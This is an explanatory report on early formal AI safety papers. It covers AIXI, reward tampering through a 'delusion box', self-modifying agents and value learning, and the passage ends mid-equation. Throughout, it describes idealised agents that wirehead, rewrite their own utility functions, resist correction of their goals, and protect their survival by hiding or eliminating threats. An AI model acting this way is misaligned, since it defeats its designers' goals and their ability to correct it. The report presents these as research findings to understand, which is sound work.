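# Research groups and venues behind early formal AI safety papers, 2010–2016

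## What were these papers about, and who wrote them?

Formal AI safety researchers state safety problems about goal-directed artificial intelligence in mathematics and try to prove results about them. A few dozen people wrote most of the field's early papers between 2010 and 2016. They asked what an AI system with goals would do if it could tamper with the signal that tells it how well it is doing, rewrite its own program, or stop people from switching it off. No machine of the time could do much of this, so they studied idealised agents defined entirely by equations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) stated the hope behind this method, which was that equations could describe how future AI systems would behave and reveal harmful behaviour before anyone built them.

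### Agents, rewards and utility functions

Nearly all of these papers start with an agent and its environment. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation. The history is the full record of actions and observations so far. The agent also has a model of its environment, which gives the probability of each possible next observation for each action. In Hibbard's example, a car's model includes the probability of seeing a particular diner on the right after driving down a particular street.

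A model only predicts, so an agent also needs a measure of success to choose between actions. The simplest is a reward, a number that the agent receives from the environment with each observation and tries to maximize over time. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 at every other moment. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from such rewards.

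A utility function is a rule, part of the agent's own definition, that scores whole histories or states of the world, whether or not a reward signal reflects them. Reward is the special case in which the score is just the latest number received from outside.

The difference looks like bookkeeping until the agent becomes clever enough to reach its own sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for an agent that takes one action. Write $B(s \mid a)$ for the agent's belief that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ for its belief that it will then receive reward $r$. The reward agent picks the action with the largest

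$$V^{RL}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r,$$

while an agent with utility function $u$ picks the action with the largest

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

The reward $r$ appears only in the first formula. Suppose a chess agent that plays honestly wins 80% of the time and loses otherwise, but it could instead rewire its sensor to report 1 while it loses on the board. The reward agent values honest play at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and rewiring at 1, so it rewires. An agent whose utility function gives 1 to won boards and −1 to lost ones also values honest play at 0.6, but it values rewiring at −1, so it plays honestly.

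The reward agent here is wireheading, which means it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word recalls experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain, and Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites the classic one, Olds and Milner's 1954 study of rats. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that maximises reward. A weaker agent may never find this shortcut, and Everitt and Hutter note that the chess reward works perfectly well for such an agent.

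Usage has since become a little more consistent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward measures what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing, while in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement itself.

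Giving an agent a utility function over states of the world requires someone to write that function down. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is hard for a goal like making humans happy, and harder still when the agent stores its picture of the world in a form its designers cannot read, as a neural network does. Rewards are easy by comparison, since a person only has to hand them out in proportion to how satisfied they are. Much of the literature tries to combine the convenience of rewards with the safety of utility functions. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed value learning, in which the agent treats its correct goal as unknown and learns it from evidence, but this moves the difficulty elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of such puzzles, credits Dewey's change of design with making the wireheading problem vanish, but adds that an agent learning its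 values from people might have reason to give them a drug that makes its job easier.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

The chess example assumed that the agent already had good beliefs. Universal AI, the theory that Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onwards, concerns an agent that starts with almost none and must learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter's model of that agent is AIXI. In words, the rule is: consider every computer program that could be generating your observations and rewards, throw out those that contradict what has happened so far, give shorter programs more weight, and take the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter writes it in one line:

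$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program, a candidate for the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The last sum covers the programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves a program's weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from the current cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's life at cycle $m$. The alternating maxima and sums look ahead turn by turn, as a chess program does. The agent takes the best action on its own turns and averages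 over the possible replies on the environment's turns.

A small table can show a toy version. Suppose only two programs remain consistent with the history and the agent has one action left, either A or B.

| Candidate environment | Length | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |

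Dividing each raw weight by their sum, 3/8, gives normalised weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Action A is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, and action B is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1. The agent picks B, even though it thinks the first environment is twice as likely as the second. If there were another round, a reward of 0 after B would rule out the second program, and the agent would pick A from then on.

The agent's choice depends on the lengths of the programs. If the second program had been 4 bits long, the weights would have been 4/5 and 1/5, the two actions would have been worth 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent would have picked A. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, and the theory does not specify which one to use. Hutter and his student Shane Legg based an intelligence measure on the same weighting, and Hibbard proved that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's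 score depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment.

AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which still uses AIXI as its ideal agent, explains that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this weighting, though another agent may do better in a given environment. Hibbard argues, for example, that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system built with knowledge of roads would drive better.

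Nobody can build AIXI either, because applying the rule means finding all the programs that reproduce the agent's history. Some candidates run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, so the agent can never be sure it has finished searching. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as "only limit-computable", meaning that an algorithm could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on the right one, without anybody knowing when it had. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard version with an infinite future is not limit-computable. For the finite lifetime in the formula above, their bound for the exact agent is also one level above limit-computable. One obstacle is ties between equally good actions, which are easy to break but hard to detect.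 An agent that accepts being within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, provided the infinite version uses a slightly different definition of value.

Researchers built rough approximations of AIXI, and by 2012 one had learnt to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. The safety papers still mostly reasoned about AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. Ring and Orseau give the reason in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011): only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. That guarantee is useful for finding where the limits lie. If the ideal agent wireheads, the cause can't be a lack of intelligence. But a result about AIXI applies to a real machine only to the extent that the machine resembles AIXI, which has to be argued separately from the mathematics.

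### Informal claims first

The concerns predate the theorems and began as informal arguments that readers could accept or dismiss on taste. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to LessWrong (2020), the discussion site that grew up around his writing. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking system would come to protect itself and its goals.

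The formal papers added explicit assumptions. One example is whether AIXI would, so to speak, take drugs. In 2012 Hutter guessed informally that it probably would not, since the habit would kill it and cut off later reward, though he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau, whose agent tampered with its inputs. In their basic set-up, tampering has no downside for the agent, and the agent cannot die. The two positions therefore differ on whether tampering endangers the agent, which can be debated.

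The papers varied considerably in rigor. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments", with proofs where they could manage them. Everitt and Hutter prove a theorem. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies agents that have a reason to interfere with the learning of their own values, a problem he believed nobody had formally addressed before.

### The four groups

Most of the authors worked at or near four places. At the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, Hutter and his students extended AIXI to agents that can corrupt their rewards or change themselves. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky set up in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed its own mathematics of reasoning, decision and goals in idealised agents. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded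 in 2005, supplied much of the conceptual argument and some formal work, including Armstrong's. DeepMind, a London company that Legg co-founded in 2010 and that Google bought in 2014, built learning systems and hired several of the theorists.

Some of this work came from outside the four groups. Ring and Orseau wrote one of the period's first papers in 2011, when Ring was at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter had developed AIXI, and Orseau was at AgroParisTech, an agricultural and life-science school in Paris. Hibbard worked at a space science centre in Wisconsin, though his book also lists a MIRI affiliation.

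### How computer science ranked publications

The most prestigious publications in computer science are papers at selective conferences, rather than journal articles as in most sciences. Several reviewers read each full paper, and the programme committee rejects most of them. The leading machine learning conferences in these years were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Each accepted roughly a quarter of submissions, and a paper at either could establish a doctoral student's career.

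Workshops ranked much lower. They are small meetings, often attached to a big conference, that accept shorter or unfinished work after lighter review. Armstrong's paper appeared at one held alongside the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Technical reports and preprints, which institutions or authors release themselves, had no outside review. Hibbard released his book this way, and Everitt and Hutter posted a long version of their paper online and sent a shorter one to a conference.

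Acceptance rates are a poor guide to the venues in between. The small conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that published Dewey's paper in 2011 accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. The full-paper rate of 27% is similar to that of NIPS, but a rate depends on who submits, and the leading machine learning groups mostly sent their work elsewhere. The ranking also doesn't measure whether a paper is correct. A reader can check a proof in a technical report line by line, though few people may read it.

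### Why 2010 to 2016

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the extensions of AIXI that deal with safety, and the earliest on self-modification and on tampering with observations are both from 2011. This report starts a year earlier to include the founding of DeepMind. It ends in 2016, when two research agendas appeared, one led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah and one from MIRI. Everitt and colleagues describe both as attempts to turn the sometimes "lofty" problems into concrete questions in machine learning. After that, newcomers could work on AI safety by running experiments, and many did.

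Other start and end dates would also be reasonable. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the start of formal work to the 2000s, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and put the next break at 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared and deep learning was already changing what people expected AI to look like. They count any reasoning that uses the tools of decision theory as formal. Under this report's stricter test, a paper must state a problem in mathematics and attempt a proof. Little work from before 2010 qualifies, though AIXI is a decade older. The 2016 end date is less firm, since ANU and MIRI both kept publishing theorems after it.

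## Why did theorists of universal AI begin to study reward tampering and self-modification?

Universal AI began as a theory of learning, and most work on it remained about learning. Its theorists began to study reward tampering and self-modification because of a flaw in the theory. AIXI is separate from the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can alter its program, its memory or the channel that carries its reward. No physical machine is separate in this way. When Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau dropped parts of this assumption in 2011, most of the agents they studied deceived themselves. Controlling dangerous machines became the stated reason for such work only in 2016, in three papers from the Australian National University.

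### From Lugano to Canberra

Orseau and Ring briefly trace the theory's origins in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Ray Solomonoff found a way to assign a probability to any computable sequence, and Hutter, then at IDSIA in Lugano, used those probabilities to define AIXI. Legg then "turned AIXI inside-out" to get a measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest, the subject of his 2008 thesis at the University of Lugano. Legg and Hutter called intelligence the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues drew from that definition the safety conclusion that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

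Hutter moved to the ANU in 2006, and his group there worked mainly on learning theory. The group repeatedly studied whether an agent that starts out ignorant ends up acting as well as one that knew its environment all along. AIXI may not, because it can stop exploring, as Orseau showed in 2010. If it is sure enough that an action ends badly, it never tries that action and so never finds out if it was wrong. Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that a different rule does better in the long run. Their agent draws one candidate environment at random based on its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that candidate were true, and then draws again.

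In 2011, Joel Veness and others in the group published Monte Carlo AIXI, the best-known approximation of AIXI. It replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture over a restricted family of simple predictors, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching them all. It learnt to play Pac-Man and simple poker.

Safety was a side topic in this research. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues list self-modification and tampered observations among the directions in which researchers had extended AIXI, along with self-duplication, knowledge-seeking, decision theory and the interaction of several agents. They also map the safety agendas of the main research groups. MIRI and DeepMind had published theirs, but the reviewers had to infer their own group's agenda from its recent papers. They identified four problems: corrupted rewards or data, corrigibility, self-modification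 and decision theory.

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits Hutter, the founder of universal AI theory, with discussing agents that raise their rewards by corrupting the source of those rewards. Ring and Orseau turned this possibility into a model.

### The Simpleton Gambit and the delusion box

The two 2011 papers came from Lugano and Paris, not Canberra. They are the first two papers in that year's AGI conference volume, and they jointly won a prize for theory.

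Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, considered an agent patterned on AIXI that can rewrite its own code, in an environment that can read the code but not change it. They tested such agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, the agent can have a larger reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because no other option scores as high. If it has misread the situation and the reward never comes, it is no longer intelligent enough to recover. Orseau and Ring call an agent that can do this to itself mortal, since it can end its own pursuit of its goal.

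In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau first leave the agent's code unchanged and give it control over its senses through a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They split the environment into an inner part, which represents the real world, and the box, which sits between that world and the agent. Each action consists of a move in the inner world and a small program for the box to run. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that nothing in the inner world can read the box's program, and that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence a high enough probability for their argument.

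They compare four agents that differ only in what they score and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box | What happens if the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 permanently | It acts like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact |
| Goal-seeking | 1 point, once, when its observations show the goal reached | Feeds itself the shortest observations that count as success | It may look for a safe place first, or pursue the goal honestly |
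| Prediction-seeking | 1 point for each correct prediction of its next observation | Feeds itself something predictable | It tries to survive, but blinds itself whenever it uses the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many candidate environments it has ruled out | Avoids constant use | It protects itself in order to go on learning |

For the reinforcement-learning agent the reasoning is short. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to report 1 is worth more than $p$. Leaving the box alone is worth less than $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, a figure that generously allows a perfect reward in every world without a box. So the agent must start cheating, at the latest, once

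$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it must be more than about 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence in the box, because its score halves with every step of delay. Suppose the honest route to the goal takes ten steps, and a sequence of three observations would look like success. The agent will then use the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box passes $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The designer's mistake here was to define the goal in terms of what the agent observes.

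The prediction-seeking agent would use the box because doing so leads to fewer errors. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining candidate environments, so the number of errors depends on how much there is to learn. Learning that the world contains a box takes fewer errors than learning how the rest of the world works. Once the agent believes the box exists, it programs a predictable sequence and can avoid all further errors. The knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because a sequence it wrote itself can't teach it anything about the inner world, and remaining ignorant lowers its score.

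Ring and Orseau invite a comparison between using the delusion box and using drugs, though it fits some of their agents better than others. The reinforcement-learning agent only overwrites its reward, and goes on reasoning and taking in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which cuts them off from the world. This seemed to Ring and Orseau closer to human drug use. They also note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has no defence against the box. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, and using the box does raise the reward.

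### An agent with something to lose

These agents are immortal, so the delusion box does them no harm. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and they add a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. This agent can become permanently timid. For example, if the world deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent chooses a particular action, then after enough experience the agent never chooses that action again, even if the world has since changed and the action has become harmless.

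Ring and Orseau then argue that, with a delusion box in reach, the best reinforcement-learning agent is a survival agent. They argue this for a special case in which the agent's code can be only its original program or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to zero, and the agent can still read the true reward behind the false one. An intact agent will have set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step, while a simpleton gets 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so maximizing reward is the same as maximizing survival. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for a "safe state" in which to use the box, reached by hiding, negotiating with the environment or eliminating threats. A wireheaded machine is therefore a safety problem as well as a failed product, because even with a perfect reward it has a reason to stop anyone who might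 take that reward away.

Ring and Orseau prove the equivalence with the survival agent, and the claim that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box, only for agents that already know their environment. They say that they expect agents that have to learn to behave the same way. But *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which proposes a successor to AIXI, takes AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as given and cites the 2011 paper for it.

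Ring and Orseau judged agents by whether they behave as their designers intended, and by that standard concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. Such an agent is interested in every part of its environment, presumably including people, and Ring and Orseau's argument sets no limit on what it may do to people in order to learn.

### Putting the agent inside its world

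Even with the box and the editable code, the agent's program still ran on an infinitely fast device outside the world. Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper put that computation inside the world too. They objected that a machine built to maximise Legg's measure, namely AIXI, "would compute forever, never taking any action at all". Stuart Russell had dealt with limited computing power in 1995 by asking which program does best on a given machine, with a default action for any program that fails to answer in time. But his agent was also separate from its environment and could not die.

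Orseau and Ring begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will be. As a result, no reward-maximising agent can do as well as every other agent in the long run in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0 while giving every other agent 1. However, the agent can predict that people will one day update its software, which Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do, even in principle.

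They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The value of a history becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is everything in the agent's patch of the world at time $t$, both program and memory. The term $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the patch's earlier contents into its contents at time $t$, $u$ is the utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The formula has no separate term for actions, because an action is now part of what the world does as it runs the agent. The programmers choose only the initial program, up to some maximum length.

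Their illustration uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial program preserves the heart longest on average, which may require it to learn and react in quite sophisticated ways. Whoever judges the program applies the utility function, which need not appear anywhere inside the program.

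In a companion paper from the same year, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory, and found environments in which only truly random behaviour is optimal.

This model is more realistic than AIXI but harder to use. Orseau and Ring concede that hiding the loop of actions and observations makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about, and that people have little insight into $\rho$, which models the universe they live in. An agent inside the world that calculates the results of its actions must also reason about its own calculations. Orseau and Ring avoid this well-known difficulty because their equation scores every candidate program by how it fares and picks the best, whether or not that program handles self-reference well. Fallenstein and Soares, both at MIRI, addressed the difficulty directly in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*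 (2014), which used a similar model to study agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a proof about it.

Orseau and Ring say what they were after. Their main aim was an equation whose solution might lead to real intelligent machines.

### Which changes would an agent make to itself?

By 2016 the motive for this work had changed. Everitt and Hutter wrote two papers on control that year, and Hutter's group wrote another on death. Shorter versions of all three appeared at the 2016 AGI conference. Each introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or the argument that people should work out how to control generally intelligent agents before building any.

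Omohundro argued that a system will tend to preserve its goals because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined when this argument holds. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's next policy (the rule that maps a history to an action) or next utility function. They deliberately overstate the danger by letting the agent make any modification at any time. Learning from experience does not count as modification, because the agent is still following the same rule for turning histories into actions.

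Their three agents differ in how they value an action:

$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}\right], \quad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}\right], \quad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

In each formula, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen next, $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The hedonistic agent evaluates the result with $u_{t+1}$, the utility function it will have after the action. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function $u_t$ but assumes that it will keep following its current policy $\pi$, even if the action modifies it. The realistic agent also uses $u_t$ but predicts that it will follow $\pi_{t+1}$, the policy it will have after the action.

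The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. Some invented numbers illustrate how the three agents differ. Let utility lie between 0 and 1 at each step and let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so a steady utility of $x$ is worth $10x$ in total. Playing normally yields 0.6 a step. After the command, the agent would stop trying and get only 0.1 a step by its original utility function.

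| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of a good move plus the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant utility function is an optimal policy, because it collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could. An ignorant agent puts the same value on every modification, so it may wreck itself by accident, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock that damages its computer. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act as well as the original would have, as judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation.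 Its beliefs give every possible observation positive probability, so adopting that policy would have a strictly lower value than keeping the present one, and an optimal agent would not adopt it.

Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but others still might, for example when two options tie. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers all optimal policies. They argue that safety needs this stronger result because "we want that things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right".

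The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on the modifications, and that the agent knows in advance which of its actions will change it and how. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, since they measure performance by the same quantity that the agent maximises. The theorem also covers only what the agent actually does, not how it would act in situations it never reaches.

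More seriously, they acknowledge that an agent that keeps its goals also keeps its bad ones. If the designers got the first utility function wrong and want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. If it is supposed to learn its values through changes to its utility function, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also delete any built-in random exploration, since exploring lowers expected utility. Preserving goals therefore makes an agent safer only when the goals are right, and MIRI's researchers had by then begun to treat the resistance itself as the problem.

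### Learning the goal from the reward

The theorem has another gap. A realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it may rewrite the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues note this in a footnote and leave the problem to a companion paper, in which Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning.

They add a judge, a person or program that knows the true utility function. The judge gives an honest reward based on the state of the world, but the agent receives it only through its own sensor, which its actions may have corrupted. The agent treats each reward as evidence about which utility function the judge has, and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward.

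The paper also proves that an agent following this idea without restriction values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does, so it wireheads just as readily. In their simplest forms, earlier methods of learning goals from human behaviour have the same weakness, because the agent may alter its senses so that the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The remedy is to limit which actions the agent may take. The agent holds two sets of beliefs about reward. $B(r \mid s)$ is its prediction of the reward it will actually receive in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that an honest judge would give that reward, given the agent's uncertainty about the judge's utility function. The two agree in an honest state, and the agent may take an action only if they agree in every state the action might lead to. Consider a chess agent that does not yet know which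 positions are good, with possible rewards of −1, 0 and 1. It gives each honest reward a probability of 1/3, but it predicts a reward of 1 with near certainty if it rewires its sensor. Because $B$ and $C$ differ, it may not rewire the sensor.

Under this limit the reward drops out of the value formula:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

Everitt and Hutter's agent rates an action by the states it leads to, scoring them with each candidate utility function $u$ in proportion to its probability $C(u)$. The reward drops out of the calculation because, by ordinary probability, if the agent's predictions are consistent with its beliefs, averaging its future beliefs over all the rewards it might see gives back its present beliefs. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not make me more confident that there is milk, though seeing the milk should.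 The agent is forbidden from taking actions like opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes. They took the principle from Armstrong, who had called it the conservation of expected ethics.

The rule is attractive because designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, or work out from the agent's world model whether it believes its sensor is broken. They only need to be able to ask the agent for probabilities. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that at least one permissible action exists. It also assumes that the designers can supply a range of candidate utility functions whose implied rewards match the agent's predictions in every honest state. Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly is an open question. If the match is poor, the rule could presumably forbid harmless actions or allow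 some tampering.

The theorem removes the agent's incentive to tamper, and Everitt and Hutter add the assumption that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts them. A subtler gap is that the agent may still be indifferent between tampering and not tampering. The companion paper took care to rule out this kind of tie for self-modification.

### Death as missing probability

Hutter's group also returned to mortality, which they found was already represented in AIXI's mathematics. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) note that the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another output. Other authors had treated this shortfall as a nuisance, but Martin and colleagues interpret it as the agent's estimate of the chance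 that it is about to die. If the model gives 0.5 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that no observation comes. The agent acts only in response to observations, so without one it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which treats missing probability in its model as the chance of death behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody chose that zero, but it affects what the agent prefers. Adding a fixed amount to every reward normally makes no difference to a reward-maximiser, because its options stay in the same order. Here it can make a difference, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values change. A machine that expects a reward of 0.7 at every step while alive prefers living to dying. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it expects −0.3 per step and prefers death. For an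 agent that knows its true environment, Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are negative, it seeks such an action out.

AIXI has to learn its environment, and the longer it survives, the more it believes that the environment is safe. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2016) shows that, in the limit, AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk, because it only sees evidence from steps it survived. It may still assign a high chance of death to actions it has not taken. In the paper's words, AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

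This complicates Hutter's informal guess in 2012 that AIXI would refuse drugs because the habit would kill it. An agent that has never taken the drug can continue to expect the drug to kill it, but an agent that has started taking it and is still alive will become steadily more confident that it is safe.

The zero reward depends on letting the probabilities add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's standard correction rescales them to add up to 1, and an agent that used it would give death no probability unless some program explicitly described a death state. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from theirs, which no computer can run, in ways their analysis does not cover.

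## How did the Singularity Institute become a mathematics research group?

The Singularity Institute started from a worry about safety, whereas Hutter's group came across safety problems within a mathematical theory it already had. The institute's founding purpose in 2000, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from the institute's tax returns, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for a machine whose goals are good for people. For most of the next twelve years the institute focused on finding an audience for the idea, and it turned to mathematics in earnest only at the end of 2012.

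### One activity among many

In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the institute's staff what they were working on. GiveWell (2010) had already published his opinion that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The interview notes of Karnofsky (2011) list an odd mix of projects. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects like nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Others ran a residential programme for visiting fellows or tried to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. The staff also worked on theory, and said one of the main questions was how a program could keep rewriting itself without its overall goal changing. That question became the centre of the institute's mathematics two years later.

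The institute still had few publications at the end of 2011. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, lists five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's people between 2000 and 2011. Two were from the 2011 AGI conference, Yudkowsky's on complex values and Daniel Dewey's on value learning, and only Dewey's was built around an equation. Dewey was a research associate, a title the institute mostly gave to people who worked or studied elsewhere, and the post leaves out his paper when it counts staff alone. Peter de Blanc, who wrote the year's other formal paper, was a research fellow who received room, board and a small stipend. He had submitted a paper to the same conference, but the post lists nothing by him, and his work on changes in an agent's model of the world circulated as a preprint.

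### Three papers about values

Yudkowsky's paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, contains no theorem. He argued that what people value has many parts that do not reduce to one simple principle, and that a powerful optimiser given most but not all of them could still produce a worthless future. For example, a machine that valued pleasant experiences but had not been told that people get bored might repeat the single best experience for ever. He often criticised Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human expressions of happiness, such as smiles, because a strong enough optimiser could satisfy it by making a great many tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard disputed this reading. The argument gives a reason not to write a utility function by hand, but it offers no other method for getting one.

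De Blanc took up the narrower problem of what to do when an agent's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world and the agent then learns a better model that lacks those terms. For example, a heating system might score 1 when the room is "warm" and 0 when it is "cold", then learn that temperature has three levels. De Blanc proposed finding a translation, possibly probabilistic, between the states of the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, and using it to carry over the utilities. If the best translation treats the middle level as half warm and half cold, that level's utility is 0.5. The method works on small finite models, but it matches states by how they behave, and the designer may not have cared about the features that make the predictions agree.

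Dewey wanted to prevent wireheading without requiring anyone to write down the right utility function. His value learner holds a pool of candidate utility functions $U$ and averages over them. With $h$ for a complete history, from the agent's first action to its last, it picks the action with the largest

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

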